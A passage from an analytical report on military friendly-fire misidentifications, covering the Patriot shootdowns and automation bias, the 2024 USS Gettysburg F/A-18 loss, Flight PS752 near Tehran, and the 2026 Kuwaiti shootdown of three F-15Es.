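Hawley's team placed automation bias, which Hawley defines as unwarranted over-reliance on automation, near the end of its causal chain. In this account, engineers automated functions without asking what would be left for people to do, the Army did not face up to the system's errors, and a culture of trust, rote training and inexperienced crews followed. By the time the war began, operators were prepared to do what the machine recommended. Hawley cautions against blaming the operators too much, since they had done what the Army trained them to do.

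Hawley and colleagues also cite a narrower version from the psychologists Mosier and Skitka, who observed that people who rely on automated decisions can pay less attention to sources that contradict those decisions. This does not fit either shootdown well, because no published account describes either crew ignoring clear evidence against the missile label before launch.

The broader definition needs a standard for how much reliance is warranted. Of the ten ballistic missile labels that led to engagements, nine were right. A crew that routinely trusted that label would not have been foolish, and the same trust produced the nine intercepts that the Defense Science Board praised. If the same conduct counts as good discipline when the label is right and as bias when it is wrong, then calling it bias describes the outcome without explaining it. Trust in the anti-radiation label was much less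 justified, but the crew could not have known this because nobody had told them how broad the criteria were.

Some evidence also suggests that crews did not accept every label. They saw false missile tracks repeatedly during the war and launched at very few of them. This does not prove that they were sceptical, because some of the tracks may have disappeared by themselves or pointed at nothing the batteries were protecting. To show that bias caused the two shootdowns, an investigator would need to compare those crews with others who saw similar tracks and held their fire, and find out what the others knew. None of the published inquiries did this.

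The British board estimated that the crew of the battery that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire, while Hawley puts the time at less than 10 seconds. (He may be counting only the last stage of the decision, but he does not say so.) Either way, if the crew had distrusted the computer, they could only have waited, at the risk of being hit if the missile was real. Commanders should decide in advance whether a crew accepts that risk, based on the threat and how many friendly aircraft are flying, and the Army had already decided in favour of firing.

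The term therefore fits the Patriot force as a whole better than it fits the crews in the vans. Hawley's account is most useful for explaining the earlier decisions that made trust the only practical option.

*Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on air defense systems, argues that human control over these systems is effectively meaningless in some situations. CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses military operations, questions the widespread belief that having a human make the final decision to fire is enough to remove the danger of autonomy. The Tornado shootdown supports both arguments, because the Patriot crew decided to fire with almost nothing to base the decision on. "Meaningless" is too strong for the F/A-18 shootdown, because one person's order to ready the launchers led directly to the launch, and a different order would have saved the pilot.

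In 2004 Hawley's team recommended giving soldiers real authority over firing decisions and developing more expert crews to exercise it. By 2017 Hawley had come to think that it was in many respects unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for such a job. He still supported automatic operation against a mass missile attack, where people could not keep up. In other situations he wanted crews to learn from experience when to trust the machine, but that takes more time in the job than the Army allowed.

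## USS Gettysburg and the US Navy jets, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired on two F/A-18F Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew believed they were shooting at anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. Another narrowly missed the second jet. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

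Gettysburg used Aegis, as Vincennes had in 1988. This time the equipment that should have marked the jets as friendly was failing, and the people on watch did not know it.

US Central Command's first statement mentioned only the jet that was lost. Fortune (2024) wrote that it was unclear how the cruiser could have made the mistake when radar and radio linked it to the rest of its group. A year later, the Navy released a 152-page investigation overseen by Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarises its findings as too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the strike group (the carrier, its aircraft and its escorts), and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. The summary does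 not mention faulty equipment, which the fuller accounts discuss at length.

### The night of 21 to 22 December

Truman had been in the Red Sea for about a week, and Gettysburg had joined it on 18 December. Since October 2023, the Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times, according to Air Force Times, which gives the most detailed account of the investigation. On the evening of 21 December, Truman launched its first strikes on Yemen.

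The Houthis responded sooner than the cruiser's crew had expected. Fabey reports that the strike group spent several hours defending itself against cruise missiles and drones (*Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment*). A US official told the defense news site TWZ that the group shot down two of each (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*).

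In response to the attack, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, told investigators that the change surprised him and that he had called his superiors to voice concern. Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strikes, and according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), members of its watch team did not know when the jets would leave, how they would return or how the Houthis might respond. The air wing had prepared a briefing on air defense, but the strike group's air defense commander had not fully approved it and not every unit received it.

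The times below are in Greenwich time, three hours behind Yemen, which is why some accounts date the shootdown to 21 December.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | Truman launches the strikes |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | The Link 16 data network is down |
| 23:25 | Gettysburg fires at the first jet, and someone calls over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us" |
| 23:26 | Gettysburg has fired at the second jet |
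| Almost 23:30 | The officer in charge of the watch has still not ordered the ship to stop firing |

The jet that the cruiser destroyed had been refuelling other aircraft in flight. As it approached the carrier, its crew saw Gettysburg launch the missile and assumed that the target was a drone. Then the missile reached the top of its climb and turned toward them. The pilot recalled that he and his weapon systems officer had no options left, and they ejected just before the missile hit.

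The crew of the second jet, which had recently taken fuel from the first, saw the explosion and then another missile turning toward them. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the pilot lit the afterburners and told his colleague to wait one more second before ejecting. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one to two plane lengths behind them and fell into the sea. The Aviationist puts the distance at about 100 feet, consistent with the crew's estimate.

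### Why the jets appeared as "unknown"

A friendly jet can identify itself by answering IFF queries and by reporting its identity and position over Link 16. The Navy calls the Link 16 reports PPLI (precise participant location and identification). Gettysburg had trouble with both IFF and PPLI.

The IFF faults were intermittent. Crew members described stale IFF returns on their screens, missing Mode 5 replies, and "spiral tracks". Without the encrypted Mode 5 replies, the crew lost their strongest evidence that an aircraft was friendly. IFF also failed to correlate with the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into one track. When that happens, a jet's valid reply can reach the ship without being attached to the jet's track, so the operator sees an unidentified object.

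Link 16 had performed poorly for weeks and dropped out repeatedly in the days and hours before the shootdown. If all the published times use the same clock, the three-hour outage that evening ended more than two hours before the cruiser fired, so it cannot by itself explain why the jets were unidentified. But the investigation also lists a separate fault in the PPLI reports, which aircraft use to share their own positions. An aircraft's report can fail to reach the right track even when the data link is otherwise working.

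Radar coverage was also poor shortly before the engagements. The crew had to reduce the coverage of the ship's main radar, the SPY-1, while the cruiser's helicopter landed. An E-2D Hawkeye, a radar surveillance aircraft, was overhead, but its radar was having problems. A crew that had tracked a jet continuously on its way back from its mission would have been unlikely to mistake it for a new missile.

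Station HYPO's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* claims that the ship had one more safeguard, which automatically sent a Mode 5 query before any missile launch and prevented firing at a target that gave a valid reply. Official accounts do not confirm this for Gettysburg, but it resembles the "lethal interrogation" that the Navy was testing in 2013. If the ship had this safeguard, a fault that kept the reply from reaching the weapon system would still have allowed the launch.

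The Aviationist states that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown, but the same article lists the IFF malfunction and the Hawkeye's radar trouble among the reasons the jets appeared as unknown. "Mechanical failure" may refer only to broken parts, since the Navy later attributed the IFF problem to software.

### Two false beliefs

By the time the jets approached the carrier, Gettysburg's crew mistakenly believed that all friendly aircraft had landed and that IFF and Link 16 were working. The investigation refers to the second belief as "expectation and false belief".

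It is less obvious why they believed that IFF was working, because several watchstanders told investigators that it failed often. The change of watch partly explains this. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new team took over in the combat information center while the jets were returning, and that its members did not know about the malfunction. Even operators who know that a system often fails may struggle to recognise an intermittent fault as it happens, because the same screen may show correct identifications a few minutes earlier or later. A missing reply also does not look like an error to the operator, since a real cruise missile does not reply either.

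The cruiser had also recently gone through a major upgrade. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* calls it the most advanced operational ship of its class, with significant improvements to its air defense equipment. The upgrade may have led the crew to expect better performance, though there is no testimony that it did.

The belief that all the aircraft had landed had more to do with communication than with sensors. It was harder to track which aircraft were still flying because they had moved from attack to defense during the night, some radio messages went unacknowledged as the aircraft returned, and the carrier and cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information. Business Insider reported that some confusion over whether the Houthi attack had ended added to the difficulty.

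The two beliefs reinforced each other. The table uses invented numbers to show the chance that an object that has not replied to IFF is a cruise missile. It assumes that cruise missiles never reply.

| What the crew believes before the query | IFF misses 1 friendly aircraft in 100 | IFF misses 30 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Many jets are still flying, so 10% of such objects are missiles | 92% | 27% |
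| Nearly all have landed, so 90% are missiles | 99.9% | 97% |

In this example, a crew would think the object was probably a friend only if it knew both that IFF was faulty and that jets were flying. A crew that knew about the faulty IFF but thought the jets had landed would be 97 percent sure that it faced a missile, and a crew that knew jets were flying but trusted IFF would be 92 percent sure. A crew that knew both facts would put the chance of a missile at 27 percent. That might still justify firing if impact were seconds away, but it would also be a strong reason to call the carrier first.

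The investigation concluded that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The Washington Times cites "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly, although the public accounts do not list them. Investigators added that physiological and psychological factors may have reduced the crew's ability to understand what was happening, and fatigue may have been one of them.

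### Which trust failed?

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on information from the ship's technology. That resembles automation bias, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that the crew was following a recommendation from Aegis to engage. Aegis showed the jets as unknown, people concluded that they were cruise missiles, and the captain decided to fire.

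The Gettysburg crew wrongly trusted that the identification system was working. They assumed that a friendly jet would show up as friendly, so they treated the absence of a friendly label as evidence of an enemy. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 also read too much into a missing IFF reply, but their computer had also labelled the jet a missile. On Gettysburg, the crew themselves judged that the unknown contact was a missile.

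Questioning the computer's recommendations more strictly would therefore have done little for this crew, because they had none to question. They needed to know whether their equipment was working. An operator can partly test this by querying an aircraft known to be friendly, such as the ship's own helicopter, and checking that the reply appears on the right track, but an intermittent fault could pass that test and then recur. A separate count of the jets that had taken off and landed would have been a useful check because it would not have depended on IFF or Link 16.

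The crew showed automation bias in a limited sense, because they accepted what was on the screen despite evidence against it. But no one had told the new watch team about the malfunction, which made relying on the screen look more reasonable than it was.

### A cruiser that seldom worked with its carrier

Gettysburg was the strike group's air defense commander, responsible for coordinating the group's protection from aircraft and missiles, but it had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Over the whole deployment, the cruiser and the carrier had spent nearly 60 percent of their time at sea apart.

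Gettysburg and the carrier's air wing had also had little practice together. The Navy cut a ten-day exercise at sea to two days because it was short of a refuelling ship on the US East Coast. One official in the strike group complained to investigators that crews simply moved down a list of tasks, with no time to find out what did not work and try something else. The investigation found that the lost training made it harder for the ship and the air wing to operate together. An exercise in which friendly aircraft returned during a simulated missile attack would have tested the procedures that failed, though the finding does not prove that eight more days at sea would have saved the jet.

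The equipment failures were also an organisational problem. Crews had seen them, but TWZ reports that information about them did not travel properly up the chain of command, and the strike group left the IFF faults largely unaddressed. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the system that allowed Gettysburg to work with other units, affecting functions that included identification, tracking and weapons coordination. The people deciding whether to fire that night nevertheless believed the equipment worked.

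Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who endorsed the investigation, accepted part of the responsibility. He wrote that, as fleet commander, he had failed to assess the accumulated risk from the strike group's equipment and proficiency. He thought an accurate assessment would have encouraged people to question more and to support the ship better. His admission is important because no single weakness would have looked decisive to a commander, but the shortened exercise, the separation, the unreliable IFF and the poor data link became much more dangerous when they all affected the same ship in combat.

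### Almost five minutes without an order

At 23:25 a military lawyer with the strike group saw blue tracks, which mark friendly units, on what the group had identified as an anti-ship cruise missile. The call to stop shooting followed. So at least one display in the strike group showed the correct identity at about the time of the first shot.

According to the investigation, the battle watch captain did not order anyone to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. The delay was a serious failure. Gettysburg fired its second missile, at the second jet, within about a minute of the first, so only an order in that minute could have prevented the second launch. The rest of the delay prolonged the danger to the third aircraft and anyone else still in the air.

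Investigators also concluded that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at RAND, told Task & Purpose that subordinate commanders have some freedom to act, but a superior must override an order that may be wrong or dangerous. That is hard when the superior has a minute to hear a warning, connect it with the cruiser's target and get an order through. The admiral's staff could more easily have prevented the first shot by making sure earlier in the evening that the cruiser's crew knew which aircraft were still flying.

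Even a prompt warning might not have worked. TWZ reports confusion over what Gettysburg was shooting at and calls to cease fire that people ignored or did not hear. A Navy helicopter commander who saw one of the missiles told investigators there was no warning before the launch. If the cruiser had announced its target first, the carrier or the aircrews would have had at least a brief chance to object.

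### The verdict on the captain

The investigation blamed Hodges most heavily. It called his decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him. It also found that he had low situational awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. Action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown.

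There is some tension between these findings, because a captain's decision may be reasonable given what he actually knew but not given everything he could have learned from his crew and equipment. In 1988 the Navy defended the captain of Vincennes largely by citing what his crew had reported to him. The Gettysburg investigation judged Hodges by what he could have learned, and added that he had been able to understand and reduce both the equipment faults and the weaknesses in his team's training.

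The case against the captain is strongest on the missing aircraft. He knew that the jets' missions had changed and was worried enough to call his superiors, so he had particular reason to confirm where the jets were before he fired on unknown contacts near the carrier. The case is weaker on IFF. After the shootdown, a Navy official told reporters that the IFF software problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". A captain should know that his own IFF is unreliable, since his crew can see the symptoms, but he could not have been expected to diagnose and repair a software fault that affected ships throughout the fleet.

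More than 30 of the Navy's surface warships had fought in these operations, and only Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet. If other ships had the same fault without the same result, something about Gettysburg's crew or situation must also have mattered. But one shootdown among more than 30 ships is too little evidence to show how risky the fault was. The other crews may never have had an unidentified friendly jet approach during a missile attack. In an earlier near miss in the same campaign, in February 2024, a German warship mistakenly targeted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, but its missiles failed to reach the drone because of a technical malfunction, according to Business Insider.

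The Navy has not disclosed whether it punished Hodges. A senior official told reporters that the Navy had taken "accountability actions" but that he felt no obligation to publish them. *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) reports that Hodges handed over command at sea on 30 January 2025, and The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour. In the Navy, a captain is "relieved" whenever a successor takes over, so the term does not imply dismissal.

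The secrecy caused discontent within the strike group. Investigators found that aircrew were upset because they saw no action to prevent another shootdown and little accountability for the first. The investigators said this might explain why the pilot's account of his ejection reached social media. Kirk Lippold, a retired Navy commander, told Task & Purpose that the public and lawmakers need to know the root causes of the strike group's aircraft losses and who was held accountable.

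### Repairs and later results

By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis weapon system, including the IFF software. The lost jet was worth slightly more, at roughly $60 million. The official who described the fleet-wide fault said the Navy was still "on a path" to clearing the backlog of software problems, so the repairs were not complete when the Navy released the investigation.

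The same official listed 15 initiatives to improve combat training, led by the Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center, which teaches tactics to ship crews. The Navy also set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to apply lessons from mishaps to training, according to Breaking Defense, and Hakimzadeh recommended sending the investigation report to dozens of units. Without details of the 15 initiatives, it is hard to judge whether they address this failure. The useful ones would teach a new watch team to ask, before it takes over, which systems are faulty and which friendly aircraft are still in the air.

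Later evidence of progress is mostly about how quickly the Navy makes changes. Military Embedded Systems reports that Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson, who manages the Navy's combat systems, said the fighting in the Red Sea and a later operation, Epic Fury, had helped the Navy send software fixes to deployed ships faster than before. Naval Surface Force, U.S. Pacific Fleet quotes Admiral Kilby, the Navy's second-ranking officer when it released the investigation, praising the development center for bringing combat lessons into training. Kilby was the center's first commander. Neither officer gave figures for how often ships still misidentify friendly aircraft.

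The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, was less satisfied, writing in its report for the 2025 fiscal year that tests continued to show problems with hardware reliability and software stability in the Aegis display system and the SPY-1 radar. The Navy expects to finish follow-on testing of the versions concerned in the 2027 fiscal year, and DOT&E will then issue a classified report. Crews rely on the display and the radar, as well as IFF, to judge whether an aircraft is friendly, though these findings do not directly concern the IFF fault.

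The Navy knew of IFF problems on Aegis ships long before 2024. In its fiscal 2016 budget documents, it planned a phased program to fix the remaining difficulties Aegis ships had working with other units, including their use of IFF. The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) records that Congress cut $38.7 million from a group of Aegis projects that included IFF and this program. There is no evidence that the planned work would have covered the fault on Gettysburg or that the cut delayed its repair.

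## Misidentification with less automation: Flight PS752 in 2020 and Kuwait in 2026

The shootdowns described so far all involved Aegis or Patriot, so they cannot show which errors would have happened without such systems. In two other cases, people seem to have identified the target with much less help from a computer. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian missile unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. On 2 March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three US Air Force F-15E fighters over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived.

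### Flight PS752

A US drone strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani on 3 January 2020. At about 02:00 Tehran time on 8 January, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed US troops, and waited for the United States to strike back. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from Iran's regular army, had moved missile units to positions around Tehran.

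One air defense unit west of Tehran was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radars and short-range missiles. The city's international airport stayed open, and nine airliners took off that night before Flight PS752.

The main sources are the Iranian accident reports and *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (Government of Canada, 2021), a review by a team of Canadian officials. The Canadian team accepted the times in the table for the flight and the missiles but doubted Iran's claims about when the unit moved and became operational.

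| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:54 | The unit moves about 100 metres, according to Iran |
| 05:55 | The airliner receives clearance to start its engines, after a request to the military |
| 06:07 | The unit switches from standby to operation, according to Iran |
| 06:12 | The airliner takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects it |
| 06:14:19 | He tries to report the target to his command |
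| 06:14:39 | He fires the first missile |
| 06:14:56 | The missile explodes near the aircraft |
| 06:15:09 | He fires the second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft crashes |

### How the misalignment changed the display

A Tor crew has to align the system with true north, or the display will show every target in the wrong direction. According to the Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation Factual Report* (2020), the crew did not realign it properly after the move, and the display was off by 107 degrees. (Iran's final report, in March 2021, gave 105.) The 2020 report compares the airliner's true position with what the operator saw.

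| | True | On the display |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from the unit to the aircraft | 143° (southeast) | 250° (west-southwest) |
| The aircraft's course | 309° (northwest) | 52° (northeast) |

Adding 107 degrees to 143 gives exactly 250. Adding it to 309 gives 416, or 56 after subtracting a full circle, which is close to the reported 52.

The airliner was leaving the airport but flying toward the missile unit, much as Flight 655 had flown toward Vincennes. It was southeast of the unit, at a bearing of 143 degrees, so a course of 323 degrees would have taken it straight to the unit. Its actual course was 309 degrees, 14 degrees off. The error rotated the aircraft's apparent position and course by about the same angle, so it did not make a receding aircraft look like an approaching one.

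The misalignment made the aircraft seem to be coming from the direction of Iraq and heading for Tehran, as the operator would have expected of a US cruise missile. With correct alignment, the display would have shown it coming from the airport on an ordinary departure route.

The misalignment did not affect the system's readings of the airliner's height, climb or speed, so the Government of Canada concluded that the misalignment should not have caused the launch by itself. It is less clear how easily the operator could have used these readings. The Canadian team writes in one passage that a Tor in good condition should let its operator tell a cruise missile from a large airliner, and in another that the system cannot easily do so by itself. Both may be true, because a climb takes time to notice and the team did not know how precisely this unit displayed height.

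The Tor's computer played a smaller part in identifying the target than Patriot's did in the loss of the Tornado. It picks out radar contacts that meet set criteria and displays them as targets. The Canadian team's experts said displays of this kind typically show only an icon for an unidentified object. Neither Canadian nor Iranian investigators reported that the computer labelled the airliner a missile. According to Iran, the operator analysed the information himself and classified the target as a threat.

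He may also have had no usable IFF. Civilian controllers received the airliner's transponder signals until the first missile exploded. But according to the Canadian team's experts, Russian military interrogators use a different frequency band from civilian transponders, so if the unit had one, the airliner could not have answered it. The team could not find out whether the unit had IFF or whether it was switched on.

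The Tor also has a television camera, which might have shown the airliner's flashing lights in the dark, though experts said other lights near the horizon could have made them hard to see. Nobody has established whether the operator used the camera.

### Why the operator fired without permission

Iran's procedures required the operator to report a target to a coordination center and wait for an order to fire. He was not allowed to fire if he could not reach the center. He tried to report the target 23 seconds after detecting it, but the center's recordings do not contain the message. He fired 20 seconds after that attempt, without having received a reply.

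Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the IRGC's aerospace force, said the operator had 10 seconds to decide. He suggested that the network was overloaded or jammed. The Government of Canada found no evidence of jamming and considered overload plausible, though it could not confirm that the operator had tried to call. It also said an outage should have affected other units.

The published reports do not include the operator's explanation. Hajizadeh said the air defense network had detected incoming cruise missiles several times that night and warned all units. An operator who believed one was approaching would have expected people to die if he held fire while his command was silent. He might have been among them, because attackers usually try to destroy air defense units first.

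The rule made holding fire the default when communications failed. But the vehicle could launch without the center's approval, so this safeguard depended on the operator obeying the rule when he had the most reason to break it. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado, by contrast, had rules that let them fire in self-defense.

Inexperience may not explain the decision either. The Canadian team obtained unconfirmed information that the operator may have trained others to use the Tor.

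He had another chance to stop in the thirty seconds between the two launches, but he fired again because the target was still flying. The first missile had probably already done the fatal damage. *Forensic's Factual Analysis*, an online copy of the Canadian report, also cites missile experts' opinion that he could probably have made a missile in flight miss by ending its radar guidance (*Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*).

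### Canada's criticism

Iran's final report blamed the operator's errors and treated the rest of the military's conduct as outside its scope. Canada's government agreed that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target, and found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown. But it rejected the idea that a few junior soldiers were responsible, and it criticised the unit's commanders and the officials who kept the airport open.

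Its case against the commanders depends largely on the earlier flights. If the unit was tracking aircraft all night, its command should have noticed that the directions the unit reported did not match those from other radars. Iran says the misalignment dated from the move at 04:54 and the unit stayed on standby from then until 06:07. Four airliners left the airport between the move and Flight PS752, but the last departed at 05:39, when the unit was still on standby by Iran's account. Flight PS752 would therefore have been the first departure to appear on the misaligned display. The Canadian team found it hard to believe that a unit on the highest alert had been on standby for more than an hour.

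The disagreement bears on the cause of the shootdown as well as the blame for it. If Canada is right and the misalignment already existed, the operator saw at least four airliners in the wrong place and did not fire at them. Something other than the misalignment must then have led the operator to fire on Flight PS752, and the failed call to the coordination center is the most obvious candidate. If Iran is right, the earlier flights are not evidence of how the operator handled a misaligned display. Iran has not released the unit's recordings, which might settle the question.

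The flight was also late because the airline had to unload baggage to reduce the aircraft's weight. FlightGlobal noted that the Iranian investigators do not appear to have analysed how the delay affected what followed.

The criticism of keeping the airport open depends less on disputed facts. Iran's military had rated the risk of misidentifying a flight from Tehran as "low", but "high" on four air routes near the Iraqi border. The Canadian team saw little basis for the difference, since Iran had placed missile units on high alert close to the airport's flight paths. Iran gave airlines no official warning before the shootdown. The US aviation regulator barred American airlines from Iranian airspace at 03:40 because of the risk of misidentification, but its notice did not go to Ukraine.

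Iran took one precaution that covered Flight PS752. From about 04:00, the military had to approve each departure before the engines started, so that the air defense network would recognise civilian flights. Iran says the military had the flight plan for PS752, approved its departure and was receiving civilian radar data about it. Nobody has shown that any of this information reached the operator, who shot the aircraft down less than 20 minutes after the approval.

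The Canadian team had classified intelligence but no access to the Iranian witnesses or the unit's equipment, so its findings about the commanders are mostly judgements of what a competent command would have noticed. Canada was also seeking compensation from Iran, which gave it an interest in blaming the state rather than one soldier. The open airport and the lack of any warning would support much of its criticism even without the intelligence.

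### The legal proceedings

Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft. By mid-2021, an Iranian military prosecutor had announced indictments against 10 people without publishing their names or what each had allegedly done.

The parties to the international case are still disputing which body may hear it. In January 2024, Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom brought a case against Iran before the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel. The council rejected Iran's objection to its jurisdiction in March 2025, and Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice. European Pravda's *Украина, Канада, Британия и Швеция внесли новый документ* (2026) reports that the four countries filed their joint reply on 27 March 2026. If they win the appeal, they will still have to prove their case before the ICAO council.

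ICAO rules had put Iran in charge of investigating a shootdown by its own forces because the aircraft crashed in Iran. The association of victims' families says ICAO has amended these rules to deal with such conflicts of interest, for example by letting another state take over the investigation. According to Radio Farda's *پیگیری خانوادههای جانباختگان پرواز ۷۵۲ به اصلاح مقررات هوایی بینالمللی انجامید*, the association expects the amendment to bind states from November 2028.

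### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Much less is known about the Kuwaiti case. The three F-15Es went down at 07:03 local time on 2 March 2026 while supporting Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot them down by mistake, and that Kuwait had acknowledged this. US Central Command did not name the weapon, and "air defenses" can include fighters as well as ground-based missiles.

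The more specific account comes from unnamed sources. People familiar with the incident told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 of the shootdowns, and that by 3 March a ground-based missile was no longer the leading theory (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). The Wall Street Journal, citing three people who knew of the initial reports, described a single F/A-18 that fired three missiles. TWZ repeated that account in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) but could not confirm it independently.

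| Question | US Central Command | Unnamed sources in the press |
|---|---|---|
| Who fired? | Kuwaiti air defenses | One Kuwaiti F/A-18, or at least one |
| With what? | Not stated | Three missiles launched from the air |
| In what circumstances? | During attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones | As Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace |
| Why? | Under investigation | No explanation |

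The physical evidence fits the press account. Video appears to show one F-15E spinning down with its tail on fire and both vertical fins missing. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested shots from behind, probably by heat-seeking missiles with small warheads. TWZ reasoned similarly but added that the damage did not rule out a missile fired from the ground. Heat-seeking missiles emit no radar signal for an aircraft to detect, which would also explain why three crews might have had no warning.

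None of this explains why the Kuwaiti pilot misidentified the F-15Es. The former pilot said a pilot should first query an unknown aircraft by IFF and, if there is no friendly reply, fly close enough to identify it by sight. He found it hard to see how anyone could mistake an F-15E for an Iranian aircraft. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their transponders on, or whether the Kuwaiti pilot queried them or saw them clearly. Kuwaiti forces had reason to be tense because an Iranian drone had killed six US soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before.

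By late September 2026, officials had still not published a full explanation. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports a count by the US Congressional Research Service of four F-15Es lost in the campaign: three to friendly fire over Kuwait and one on a combat mission over Iran in April. The count confirms the number of losses and their general cause, but does not explain how the error happened. Because all three friendly-fire losses came from one incident, they also provide little evidence of how often such errors occur.

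As early as 5 March, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported a general consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible, although it mentioned the Wall Street Journal's report and allowed that human error might be to blame. A Patriot was a reasonable first guess, given the shootdowns of 2003. But the article also noted that an F-15 looks very different on radar from the ballistic missiles that Patriot was there to stop, and could not explain why the software would confuse them. If a fighter pilot was responsible instead, there is no such confusion to explain, and the incident is weak evidence about the dangers of AI.

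### Which causes recur

An error rate cannot be estimated from these two cases, because both are known only because they ended in a shootdown, and nobody has counted how many aircraft Tor operators or Kuwaiti pilots identified correctly. The Tor case shows that an operator can misidentify an aircraft without a computer classifying it as hostile, but not whether automated classification makes such mistakes more or less common.

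The clearest factor these cases share is the expectation of attack. The Tor operator was waiting for cruise missiles, the Kuwaitis were under attack by drones, and the crews of Vincennes and Gettysburg had expected an attack or just experienced one. But this cannot be a sufficient cause, because eight airliners left Tehran safely between Iran's missile attack and Flight PS752, under much the same tension.

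In the Iranian case, as with the Tornado, other people in the same organisation had information that could have saved the aircraft. US and Kuwaiti commanders presumably also knew that F-15Es were flying over Kuwait, but nobody has said publicly what the pilot had been told.

These incidents also involved repeated firing. The Tor operator launched again after the target survived, Gettysburg fired at a second jet, and the Kuwaiti pilot reportedly fired three times. Firing once does not show the shooter whose aircraft the target is, so unless someone intervenes, the shooter has no new reason to doubt the identification.

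The published accounts of Flight PS752 do not describe a computer labelling the airliner a missile or an accidental launch caused by automatic mode, as happened in the Patriot cases. There is also no evidence that the operator had been trained to trust such a label, as the Army's Patriot crews had been. Those errors seem to depend on automation. Automation bias fits the Tor operator only loosely. He relied on a display that gave wrong directions because it was misaligned, but he identified the aircraft himself.

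The Kuwaiti case is a less certain contrast because automation may have played a part. A ground controller may have directed the pilot to his targets, and the controller may have relied on a computer-generated picture of the sky. Press reports don't mention automation, but that may only reflect how little their sources disclosed. No investigation has yet described the steps before the first launch.

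Flight PS752 can be read as a case for more automation. The Government of Canada thought that a missile unit beside an international airport should have had IFF, a data link or some other means of recognising civilian aircraft. With the unit's display misaligned by 107 degrees, IFF would have worked better than a data link. A data link would have correctly placed the airliner to the southeast, while the unit's own radar showed an unidentified target to the west-southwest. The operator might have taken them for two aircraft, though an alert one could have noticed that his radar showed nothing where the airliner was supposed to be. A compatible IFF interrogator pointing the same way as the radar would have queried the right aircraft, and the reply would have appeared on the target he was about to shoot.

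## Experiments on how people use a machine's identification

Experimenters can approximate rerunning an accident under different conditions by showing many people the same targets and changing only the display or the machine's advice. An accident itself shows only how one crew behaved once. The loss of the Tornado, for example, cannot show whether the Patriot crew would have held fire if their screen had labeled the aircraft differently.

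### New displays for ships' officers

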